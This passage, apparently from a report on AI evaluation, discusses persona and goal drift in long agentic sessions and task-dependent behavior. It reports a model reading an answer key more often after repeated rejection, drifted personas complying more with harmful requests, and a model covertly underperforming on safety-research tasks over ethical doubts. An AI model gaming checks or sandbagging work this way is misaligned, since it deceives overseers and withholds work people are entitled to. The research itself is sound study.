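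A model can complete a long task without having a lasting goal of its own. METR runs each task six times independently, so a model can do perfectly by adopting the goal at the start of each run, keeping it until the work is done and then dropping it. To find a lasting goal, researchers would need to give the same model unrelated assignments and check whether it favoured the same outcome in all of them, even when that made the assigned work worse.

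### Drift over long sessions

METR grades the result of a task, so a model can succeed on a long one even if its character changes along the way. Jhaveri and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's persona, the character it presents, drifts during long conversations and long agentic sessions. In one of these studies, the further a model was from its usual persona, the more readily it complied with harmful requests. An assistant could therefore refuse a request in the first hour and accept the same request in the tenth, with no change to its weights.

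The instructions and events that build up during a session can also displace an agent's assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies this pressure and cites a simulation of a vending-machine business in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over very long runs.

Setbacks are one source of such changes. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, without any other provocation. The model expressed more frustration, and its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on the model's own accounts of solving problems reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even with an identical history of rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues expect longer tasks to create pressure for steadier responses, since an agent that fails often must repeatedly decide whether to persist, change its approach or ask for help. Much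 of that pressure would act through training, as with Birch's reversals.

A model's behavior can also depend on what the work is for. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on work framed as safety research, and that this drop was associated with ethical doubts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. This is a single comparison between two versions, but the newer model was less consistent across tasks, perhaps because its own preferences influenced its work more.
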